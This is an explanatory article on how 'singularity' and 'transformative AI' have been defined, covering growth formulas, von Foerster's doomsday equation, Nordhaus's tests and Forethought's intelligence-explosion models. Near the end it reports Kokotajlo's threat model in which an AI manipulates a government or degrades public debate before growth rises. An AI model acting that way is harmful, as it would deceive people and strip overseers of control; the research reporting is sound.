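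Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong Event Horizon claim rules this out because the forecaster would have to predict what minds smarter than his own will do. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that his curve rises too slowly, since progress will speed up once the researchers run on transistors instead of neurons. These two claims also conflict with each other, because confidently predicting a rapid ascent to superintelligence means predicting what superhuman minds will do.

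The weakest of the strong claims about the Singularity is that the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated this claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To predict its moves, a person would have to play chess at its level. But a spectator who can't predict the moves can still make a sensible guess about who will win.

The strong Intelligence Explosion claim is unusual in setting a numerical threshold. Each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than 1.000 further improvements of similar size. Good's argument lacked this condition. If the average is below one, the gains die out, and if it is above one, they keep growing until they reach a physical limit. However, the threshold does not determine the speed. At an average of 1.001, the number of improvements per round takes 693 rounds to double, or nearly 58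 years if each round lasts a month. Applying the threshold would also require deciding what counts as one improvement and when two are of similar size.

Yudkowsky complained about people who mashed the schools of thought about the Singularity into "Singularity paste", but individual writers' views are hard to separate. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of questions and answers about AI that drew on Yudkowsky's division into schools, thought many versions of the Singularity combined ideas from more than one school. Kurzweil, for example, gives AI a major role and makes points about prediction similar to Vinge's.

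### Sandberg's nine meanings

By 2010, the list of meanings had grown to nine. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the futurist Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the number of meanings "unfortunately large". He and Vinge had agreed in the 1998 debate that people could reasonably use the word in several ways. Sandberg named proponents but did not attach a test to each meaning, so the tests in the table below are only suggestions.

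The last column applies each meaning to an imaginary world in which a company has built an AI that beats the best human experts at every intellectual task, yet the world economy still grows at 3 percent a year. In 1998 the philosopher Max More predicted a milder version of this, "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought even a superintelligence would need money, people's cooperation and time to build things.

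| Meaning | A proponent | Possible test | Met in the 3 percent world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology and output grow exponentially or faster | Yes, if steady exponential growth is enough |
| Self-improving technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist | Teams with the newest tools develop the next ones sooner than equal teams with older tools | Depends on facts not given |
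| Intelligence explosion | Good | Each AI improves its successor by at least as much as the last one did, in no more time | Depends on facts not given |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation | An AI beats the best experts across nearly all intellectual tasks | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Careful forecasts do no better than guesses | Not for economic growth; otherwise open |
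| Phase transition to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin, cyberneticist | AIs or some larger organism take over most decisions from individual people | Depends on facts not given |
| Complexity disaster | Didier Sornette, physicist | Growing instability ends in a crisis, after which growth follows a different pattern | No |
| Inflexion point | Theodore Modis, physicist | Yearly progress peaks and begins to fall | No |
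| Infinite progress | Almost nobody; perhaps Frank Tipler, physicist | Some measure of progress reaches infinity by a fixed date | No |

The example clearly fits only one meaning, and only because a superintelligence is part of the example. Whether it fits "accelerating change" depends on how that term is read. Sandberg's description includes "exponential or superexponential" growth, and growth of 3 percent a year is already exponential, with output doubling about every 23 years. On a literal reading, the world met this standard long before it had any superhuman AI. If the growth rate itself has to rise, the example doesn't meet the standard.

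Four of the answers depend on facts that can't be determined from the AI's abilities or the growth rate. For example, the owner might forbid the AI to work on its successor, which would prevent an intelligence explosion. Or the AI could be improving itself rapidly inside one building while a lack of power stations and planning permission holds back the rest of the economy. Sandberg allowed for this second case by distinguishing a local singularity, confined to one entity or a small group, from a global one. He also distinguished four speeds, from the timescale of computers to that of history. Combined with the nine meanings, these distinctions give 72 possibilities, though many of them make no sense.

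The term "phase transition" is open to interpretation for a similar reason. Sullivan had already imagined a change that most people would call the end of human history, in which human beings dissolve into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist records only a modest rise in national output.

Bostrom's verbal question from 1998 had only grown larger, with nine meanings to choose from instead of three components.

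### Who dropped the word

Some of the people who had done most to clarify the word "singularity" decided to stop using it. Yudkowsky wrote on his website that the word had a much narrower meaning when he and others founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but had since picked up "unsavory connotations". He said the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with trends in computer hardware, and advised readers to "forget the word". In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk, called their survey of the subject *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* because many readers associated "singularity" with claims the two did not mean to defend.

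Bostrom (2014) avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* because people had used it confusedly in many different senses and because it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopianism. He wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead.

The change also made his argument easier to assess. Bostrom said his argument did not need to rest on fitting curves to past economic growth. While he and Kurzweil used the same word, a reader who found a flaw in Kurzweil's curves might think it counted against Bostrom's argument too. But the new terms removed only the ambiguity, since "superintelligence" still has borderline cases and "intelligence explosion" still needs a specified speed and a way to measure it.

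Other authors kept the word and stated which sense they meant. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes a chain of claims that runs from self-improving AI through an intelligence explosion to a singularity. He uses "singularity" only for the last step, a fundamental discontinuity in human history, so readers can dispute any of the claims without confusion about what the word means.

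The broad sense may still be worth keeping. Doctors use "cancer" for many diseases that involve uncontrolled cell growth. The word is useful for naming a hospital department or a research fund, though it is too general to guide treatment. "Singularity" could likewise name a family of claims about technology that speeds up its own development and minds that surpass ours. These claims have some unity because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, the core ones support one another. For example, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research bears on all three schools. On this view, the broad sense is adequate for a conference title, but forecasts should use one of the narrower senses.

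The term can be used too broadly, though. According to Transpolitica, Singularity University, which teaches courses on fast-growing technologies, uses "singularity" to mean little more than the rapid disruption when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography did with film. By that standard there have been dozens of singularities, none of which required a superhuman mind. The different meanings are still worth distinguishing, according to More, who asks in a later essay whether people could sustain accelerating change while avoiding both an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon.

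## Can a growth formula say when a singularity happens?

A growth formula has to specify which quantity grows and how fast, details that most verbal accounts of the singularity left open. Some formulas also give a date for the singularity, though not those for exponential growth, the kind people most often associate with technology.

The position of the "knee" in an exponential curve, where popular accounts often say slow growth turns into fast growth, depends only on how the chart is drawn. Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and we plot its first hundred years on a square chart. The line seems to turn upwards at about year 72, where its slope on the page reaches 45 degrees. If the chart covers two hundred years instead, the turn moves to about year 162, and year 72 lies on a stretch that looks flat. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same height, the line is straight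 and has no knee. Kurzweil therefore had to choose a threshold himself to get the year 2045 from his curve.

### How a quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date

A growth curve can have a special point of its own if growth speeds up enough. Economists often write the feedback like this:

dA/dt = gA^φ

Here A is the quantity, such as the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per year. The constant g sets the initial growth rate, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the current level of A affects its growth. When φ = 1, the yearly gain is proportional to A, which gives exponential growth. As A rises, the percentage growth rate falls if φ is below 1 and increases if φ is above 1.

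To find out where this leads, start A at 1 and add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/(gA^φ) years. If φ is above 1, the later gains take so little time that the total for every gain from 1 to infinity is finite:

t* = 1/((φ − 1)g)

This is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity grows without limit as a fixed date approaches. The table shows the result when g is 0.03, which means growth starts at 3 percent a year.

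| φ | Growth reaches 20 percent a year after | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never |
| 1.1 | 283 years | 333 years |
| 1.5 | 57 years | 67 years |
| 2 | 28 years | 33 years |

The date is very sensitive to φ, and φ is hard to measure. After thirty years, growth is still 3 percent at φ = 1 and has reached only 3.3 percent at φ = 1.1. Someone with noisy data could hardly tell the two curves apart, although only the φ = 1.1 curve ends in a singularity.

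On this curve, the singularity also comes with little warning. At φ = 1.5, growth takes 33 years to rise from 3 to 6 percent. A year before the singularity, A is about 4,400, and it grows from there to infinity in the final year.

Successive doublings also show why the time is finite. At φ = 1.5, the first takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. At φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff used this pattern in 1985, and Yudkowsky popularised it in a 1996 essay. In the version Ord (2026) gives in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, computers double in speed every two years until AIs take over the work of improving them. Once computers are twice as fast, the AIs also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to four years.

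Solomonoff's full model also included spending on AI. According to Sandberg, it puts the singularity between four and five years away at one rate of spending, about eleven years away at a tenth of that rate, and more than 21 years away at a hundredth.

Ord, an Oxford University researcher, has two objections to reading a date off such formulas. One is that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by its logarithm, A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. Kurzweil preferred this form too, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

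The more serious objection is that the formula treats feedback as continuous. An AI can't help design its successor's successor until someone has built the successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before it, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each cycle.

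Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's series can take less than three months, roughly how long it took to train a leading model in 2025. The first five doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed multiplies by 16 every year. Progress would be extremely fast, but no date on the curve would stand out as the singularity.

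### The population that was due to become infinite in 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. This is the most famous example of a finite-time singularity. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the hazards that limit its growth.

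They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

N is the population in year t. The best fit had t₀ = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990, and the estimates typically deviated from it by about 7 percent. The formula is the same growth equation as before, with φ = 1 + 1/k, or about 2.01, so human population had apparently followed almost the same kind of curve as Solomonoff's computers.

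Most of the constants are correct. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, but the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the fit only placed doomsday between 2021 and 2032. The paper also gives the population's doubling time as 0.445 of the time left until doomsday, whereas its own formula gives 0.50. Extended backwards, the curve implies that the first human being lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, an absurdity the paper itself points out.

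For 1960, the formula gives 2.79 billion people, close to the real figure of about 3 billion. For 2020, it gives 26.6 billion, but the real figure was about 7.8 billion. Population fell below the formula's figures surprisingly late. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts the population of 1975 at 4 billion, above the formula's 3.6 billion. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still slightly ahead in 1994 but fell behind at about that time. Sandberg dates the departure from the curve to about 1970. Both dates make sense, because the growth rate started to fall around 1970, while population was still above the formula's figures.

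The formula required annual population growth to rise from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 14 percent in 2020 and 99 percent one year before doomsday. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent.

A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg also describes, helps explain both the good fit and the failure. It assumes that a larger population includes more inventors, that their inventions raise output, and that people turn the extra output into more children until income per person is back at subsistence. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its square, so φ is 2. The last link broke when people grew richer and had fewer children. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers without more people.

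Even if people had wanted ever larger families, biology would have prevented the singularity. Children take well over a decade to become parents, so humans have the kind of minimum generation time that Ord describes.

Heinz von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he used the equation as an attention-getting warning about accelerating growth. He and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady, and thought it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), but population is still growing because death rates have also fallen.

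Supporters of such models can reply that they never meant the infinity literally. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, argue that these singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Similarly, physicists keep their theory of gravity even though its equations produce infinities, which mark where the theory stops applying.

This is a fair defence of the population formula, which implied that the old pattern of growth couldn't last until 2026. But the pattern had broken about half a century earlier, and the formula didn't show how it would break. On this reading, a calculated date is only the latest date by which the growth pattern must change, and the change could be as ordinary as people having smaller families.

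Past growth may not even follow a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three successive periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first (hunting), every 909 years in the second (farming) and every 6.3 years in the third (industry). According to Sandberg, this fitted better than a hyperbola, the type of curve von Foerster used. Hanson's model never reaches infinity, but it includes two sudden transitions in the past and suggests that another might come this century.

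### Growth explosions and Nordhaus's tests

In a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a fixed date.

Which type occurs depends on what makes machines more productive. Suppose machines do all the work and their owners reinvest part of the output in more machines. If outside inventors make the machines 10 percent more productive every year, growth keeps accelerating, but only as a Type I explosion. If higher output itself makes the machines more productive, the explosion can be Type II. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), economic activity generates data that improve the machines, and output becomes infinite in finite time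 even if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the last.

The economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether such an explosion is approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), he defined an economic singularity as the time when growth crosses 20 percent a year, though writers on transformative AI often use 30 percent. He had to choose a cut-off because his model produces a Type I explosion, in which there is no date when output becomes infinite.

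Whether the explosion happens in this model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour and other inputs with computers and software. If the elasticity is above one, information capital takes over a growing share of production and growth accelerates. If it is below one, cheaper computing eventually stops mattering because the economy is still short of things that computers can't supply. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that became 10 percent more productive each year. Growth took off after about 70 years. Wages also soared, but workers' share of income fell towards zero.

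He then used six tests to look for signs of this process in American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated three of them, and the last column shows its results as of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Too close to one to tell | Ambiguous | Left out: hard to measure |
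| Productivity growth speeds up | It had slowed sharply since 1970 | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | Left out: could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, but far from dominant | Positive | One measure strong, two mild |
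| Hidden productivity growth because of poor measurement | No broad sign of it outside information technology | Negative | Left out: no regular data |

For the two positive signs, Nordhaus also estimated how far away the singularity was, and he concluded that it was not near. In his simulation, growth crossed 20 percent when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. If the recent trend continued in a straight line, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

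The straight lines are the weakest part of this argument because he was testing for a process that accelerates. His data also stopped around 2015, before today's AI existed, so they could show that an economic explosion was not under way then but could not rule out a later one. Other economists have been less confident. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed twelve arguments in 2023 and gave even odds that AI would speed up growth about tenfold by the end of this century.

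The Stanford group tracks twelve indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence. An indicator can be rated strong merely for continuing an old rise, because the group compares each one with what its history up to 2019 would suggest if its trend had gone flat after 2010. This happened with both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets. The indicators for output and productivity growth were all neutral.

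### Intelligence as the growing quantity

The philosopher David Chalmers applied similar reasoning to intelligence in 2010, defining three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Using AI++ as a threshold would require a scale that measures the intelligence of mice, people and machines in the same units.

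Chalmers relied on his proportionality thesis to get from AI+ to AI++. Under this thesis, whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 73 generations. This growth is exponential per generation, but the length of a generation isn't part of the thesis. The thousandfold increase would take 73 years at one generation a year and about six years at one a month.

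Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing can't show that the pattern will last through many rounds of improvement, since the easiest discoveries come first. He adds that Turing's advantage was in design, and that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing machines.

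Thorstad has five general objections to the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. The first is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The other four fit different parts of the formula:

- Good ideas become harder to find, which lowers φ. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept up its pace only by increasing its research effort enormously, because each unit of research produced an eighteenth as much progress by the end.
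- Bottlenecks limit how fast the loop can run. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
- Physical constraints put a ceiling on A. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
- Intelligence may grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

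The last objection depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points a player gains multiply their expected odds against the same opponent by ten. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in odds. But Thorstad's underlying challenge still stands. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and anyone who thinks intelligence keeps pace with hardware has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

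Diminishing returns to research don't by themselves rule out a singularity either. In the standard economic model that Ord adapts, research slows for two reasons. Ideas get harder to find, which he measures with a number β, and researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, φ is 1 − β, so growth can't explode. But if AIs do the research and A measures how efficiently they run, a higher A also means more researchers on the same chips. That raises φ to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is larger than β. Growth can then explode even though each idea is harder to find than the last. Thorstad therefore needs to show that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to outweigh the growing supply of researchers, and the advocates need to show that they don't.

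Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the impact of advanced AI, have tried to estimate which effect is stronger. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the condition that progress accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the output, and applies it to three feedback loops that could build on one another.

- In a software intelligence explosion, AIs improve only the algorithms, data and training methods used to make AI. The main delay is the time needed to train a new model, about three months. Davidson and colleagues thought progress in this loop had about a 50 percent chance of accelerating.
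- In an AI-technology explosion, AIs also design better chips. Factories need many months to produce enough of the new chips, but the chance of acceleration rises to about 75 percent.
- In a full-stack explosion, robots also build the factories and dig up the raw materials. New factories take years, but the chance of acceleration is about 90 percent, since twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots.

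These odds apply after AI has automated all the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. For software, the central estimate was 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If input means all the research done so far, then at 1.2 each doubling of efficiency takes 11 percent less time than the last, and the infinite series takes about nine times as long as the first doubling. At 3.6, the series takes about two and a half times as long as the first doubling. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before.

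A limit on efficiency would stop the formula from reaching infinity but might not change much else. Davidson and colleagues guessed that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits, which is about 40 doublings. With the growth parameter at 1.2, those doublings take about 99 percent of the time that infinitely many would take. Training time is a more serious constraint, because the last few doublings would have to happen in a small fraction of the time it takes to train one AI model. Ord also points out that growth formulas like this one describe rising efficiency, and hence a growing supply of AI labour, without showing that any single AI becomes more intelligent.

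The three Forethought researchers did not set a speed at which fast progress becomes an intelligence explosion, because they thought any such threshold would be fairly arbitrary. They also warned that automation would cause an initial jump in speed even if progress then slowed. A measured speed-up at an AI company is therefore not enough to show that the condition holds.

### How sharp is the line at φ = 1?

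The clearest threshold in all these models is φ = 1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes testing for it by measuring an AI's capability over time, estimating how strongly its rate of improvement depends on its current level, and checking whether the exponent is reliably above 1. A claim that a singularity is coming would also require evidence that power, memory and other physical limits were not holding the process back. The test needs a scale with no upper limit, but scores on most AI benchmarks stop at 100 percent, even if the ability behind them keeps growing.

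Raising the exponent above 1 might make no visible difference for a long time. Suppose three economies start at the same size and grow at 3 percent a year, with exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01. After a century, they are about 19, 20 and 21 times their original size. Only the third is heading for a singularity, which is still more than 3,000 years away.

The exponent depends on how hard the remaining research problems are, how well researchers can divide up the work, and whether extra output pays for more researchers. If two companies ran the same AI model, one company's exponent could be above 1 and the other's below 1.

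## Does "transformative AI" set a clearer threshold?

One advantage of "transformative AI" over "singularity" is that it is defined by comparison with past events. The term means AI whose effects are at least comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and historians know a good deal about both.

Holden Karnofsky had a practical reason for defining transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In 2016 he was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and judged causes partly by how many people they affected and how deeply. Whether a machine had human-like emotions made little difference to that, so in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) set such debates aside and asked which developments in history had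 mattered most. He made the two revolutions the standard because he believed they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

A definition by effects can also include AI that lacks most human abilities, such as a system that only does science. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, partly because he thought there were many routes to it, not all of which required copying most of what a human brain does.

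### Karnofsky's three descriptions

Karnofsky admitted that the comparison with the two revolutions left a lot to individual judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative under this definition if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- Research: AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
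- Jobs: AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

| What a threshold has to state | Research | Jobs | AI-centred technology |
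|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Scientific ability, and the effect of what it produces | Share of 2016 jobs or wages | Effect on history |
| Cut-off | As large as the two revolutions | One half | As large as the two revolutions |
| Whose abilities or output | AI systems together | AI systems together | One technology |
| Test | Later opinion about causes | None, but someone could build one | Later opinion about causes |
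| When people can recognise it | Only afterwards | Before most of the effects | Only afterwards |

Only the jobs description has a number, and tying it to 2016 keeps the threshold fixed as the labour market changes. Although the definition is based on AI's effects, its clearest part describes what AI could do, whether or not any employer has used it.

Even the jobs description has two cut-offs, most jobs and half of world wages, and AI might reach them years apart. Office workers earn more than average, so an AI that could replace them might pass the wage cut-off while it still could not do most jobs, including those on farms, on building sites and in shops. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used the model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in American occupations and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. An AI confined to a computer would therefore fall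 well short of half of all tasks, even in a country with many offices.

Karnofsky said that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the simple one too. AI could meet only the detailed definition if, for example, governments banned it from most of the jobs it could do.

He later used a looser wording. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines the term as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". It is arguable whether even current products meet that standard. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* includes a post from December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, on whether ChatGPT was transformative AI. ChatGPT plainly didn't meet the jobs description.

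### Which part of the industrial revolution?

To compare AI with the industrial revolution, one has to choose which feature of that revolution to measure and over what period. The result depends on which of the obvious features one chooses.

Economic growth is the easiest to measure, but the answer depends on whether the threshold is based on total growth or acceleration. By rough estimates, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, and it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. The computer age has therefore already surpassed the industrial revolution in total growth over eighty years, partly because of software, but growth sped up far less sharply compared with earlier centuries than it did in the industrial revolution.

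Living standards are a worse guide. Historians still argue about how much English workers gained before the 1820s, and skeletons suggest that early farmers were often less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. A test based on health might exclude the agricultural revolution, one of the two examples in the definition.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, plotted the capacity to make war alongside output per person and found that both began to rise sharply with industrialization. But AI weapons might increase the capacity to make war without much change in output per person. There is also no unit for measuring changes in ways of life, such as the move from villages to factory towns.

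The dates of the Industrial Revolution are also unclear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place it in Britain between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, but they also use the name for the self-sustaining growth that followed and continues today. They add that historians don't agree that any single technology, even the steam engine, caused it. A definition that requires AI to "precipitate" such a transition might therefore, if read strictly, set a standard that the steam engine didn't meet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest avoiding this problem by treating AI as a method that produces a whole cluster of technologies.

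### Grades of transformation

When Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote their paper, the consulting firm Deloitte and the White House were describing AI as already transforming parts of business or society. Neither organization meant a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three grades of transformative AI to separate these uses.

| Grade | What the AI could bring about | Comparison |
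|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change in one area of society | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | The same, and so extreme that measures of human progress and well-being change radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however motivated and well equipped. This excludes fashions but still admits minor changes. One of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which has outlasted the typewriters it was designed for because people have already learned it. Few people would call the layout transformative, so the lowest grade also needs a minimum size of change, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't give.

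The grades are also based on AI's potential, since nobody can be sure in advance what a technology will do. The researchers who proposed the grades thought that wider use of AI that already existed, for surveillance or in weapons, could plausibly reach the narrow grade.

The scheme helps distinguish an AI as important as electricity from one as important as industrialisation, but it also gives "transformative AI" a second meaning. Karnofsky's term corresponds to the scheme's radical grade, while the scheme itself uses "transformative" for the grade below. A forecast of transformative AI by 2035 could now refer to either grade, unless the forecaster says whose definition it uses.

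### Turning the comparison into a growth rate

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a more exact definition for a model of when transformative AI would arrive, which she discussed in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She estimated that growth in world output rose from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now, or 20 to 30 percent a year.

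Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used the top of that range. In Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, "explosive growth" means that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year. The doubling time at a growth rate g is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which gives the following:

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (the average since 1900) | 23.4 years | 1.3 times as large |
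| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 6.2 times as large |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 times as large |

Ten years of 30 percent annual growth would expand the economy about as much as 89 years at 3 percent. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between two researchers, one gave a 65 percent chance that growth would become explosive once AI had automated the vast majority of tasks. The other gave a 10 to 20 percent chance and expected any explosive growth to be near the low end.

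The figure of ten depends on which estimate of past growth one uses. By Robin Hanson's doubling times, growth sped up 144-fold in the move from farming to industry. The same acceleration today would cut the economy's doubling time from 23 years to about two months. Both figures are estimates of the industrial revolution's effect on growth, but an economy could be far past the tenfold threshold and still far short of the 144-fold one.

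Davidson's threshold also differs from Cotra's in that it applies to actual growth in the world economy. Anyone can look up the growth figure, though only after the year is over, and the figure alone doesn't show that AI was the cause. Using world growth instead of a single country's avoids some false alarms, such as Guyana's growth of more than 60 percent in 2022, which was due to offshore oil.

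Cotra's threshold, by contrast, is based on how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it would be profitable. A powerful AI can therefore meet the threshold even if slow regulators and cautious managers delay its adoption. But no published statistic can show whether an AI meets it, because that hypothetical growth has to be estimated.

She also offered a more concrete standard, the "virtual professional", a program that can do roughly everything economically productive that an educated person can do remotely from a computer, for similar or lower cost. This is much easier to test, because one can give the program a job and see how it does. But it is a standard of ability, so it matches the growth threshold only if a large supply of such programs would speed up growth tenfold. That would depend on how much the economy still needed physical labor.

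In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, to a 35 percent chance by 2036 and a 60 percent chance by 2050. One of her main reasons was that AI had progressed faster than she expected, but another was that she had lowered her bar for "transformative". Part of the shift therefore came from the lower bar, and anyone who compares only the two forecasts will overestimate how much the evidence had moved her.

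### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought that defining the threshold by economic growth was a mistake. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), he argues that output rises some time after someone builds an AI with a new ability and people put it to use, so using growth to predict AI is like using global temperatures to predict how much coal and oil people will burn.

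A delay wouldn't matter much if everything else waited too. Kokotajlo argued that it might not. What people worried about AI need to know is when they will lose the chance to prevent a disaster, and that depends on other abilities with a delay of their own. He described several ways in which the chance could be gone before growth picked up:

- Speeding up the world economy may require AI that is cheaper than human workers in millions of jobs. To manipulate a government, one very clever system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough.
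- New products need factories, and their makers have to compete with established firms. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so that little of it ever reaches the market.
- AI that is good at persuasion might damage public debate so badly that governments can no longer agree on safety measures.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short post, adds that governments may keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, so very capable AI could exist for years without making most people richer.

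Kokotajlo pointed to the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really take off until about 1850. Someone waiting for growth figures to show that Europe would dominate would have been about 150 years late.

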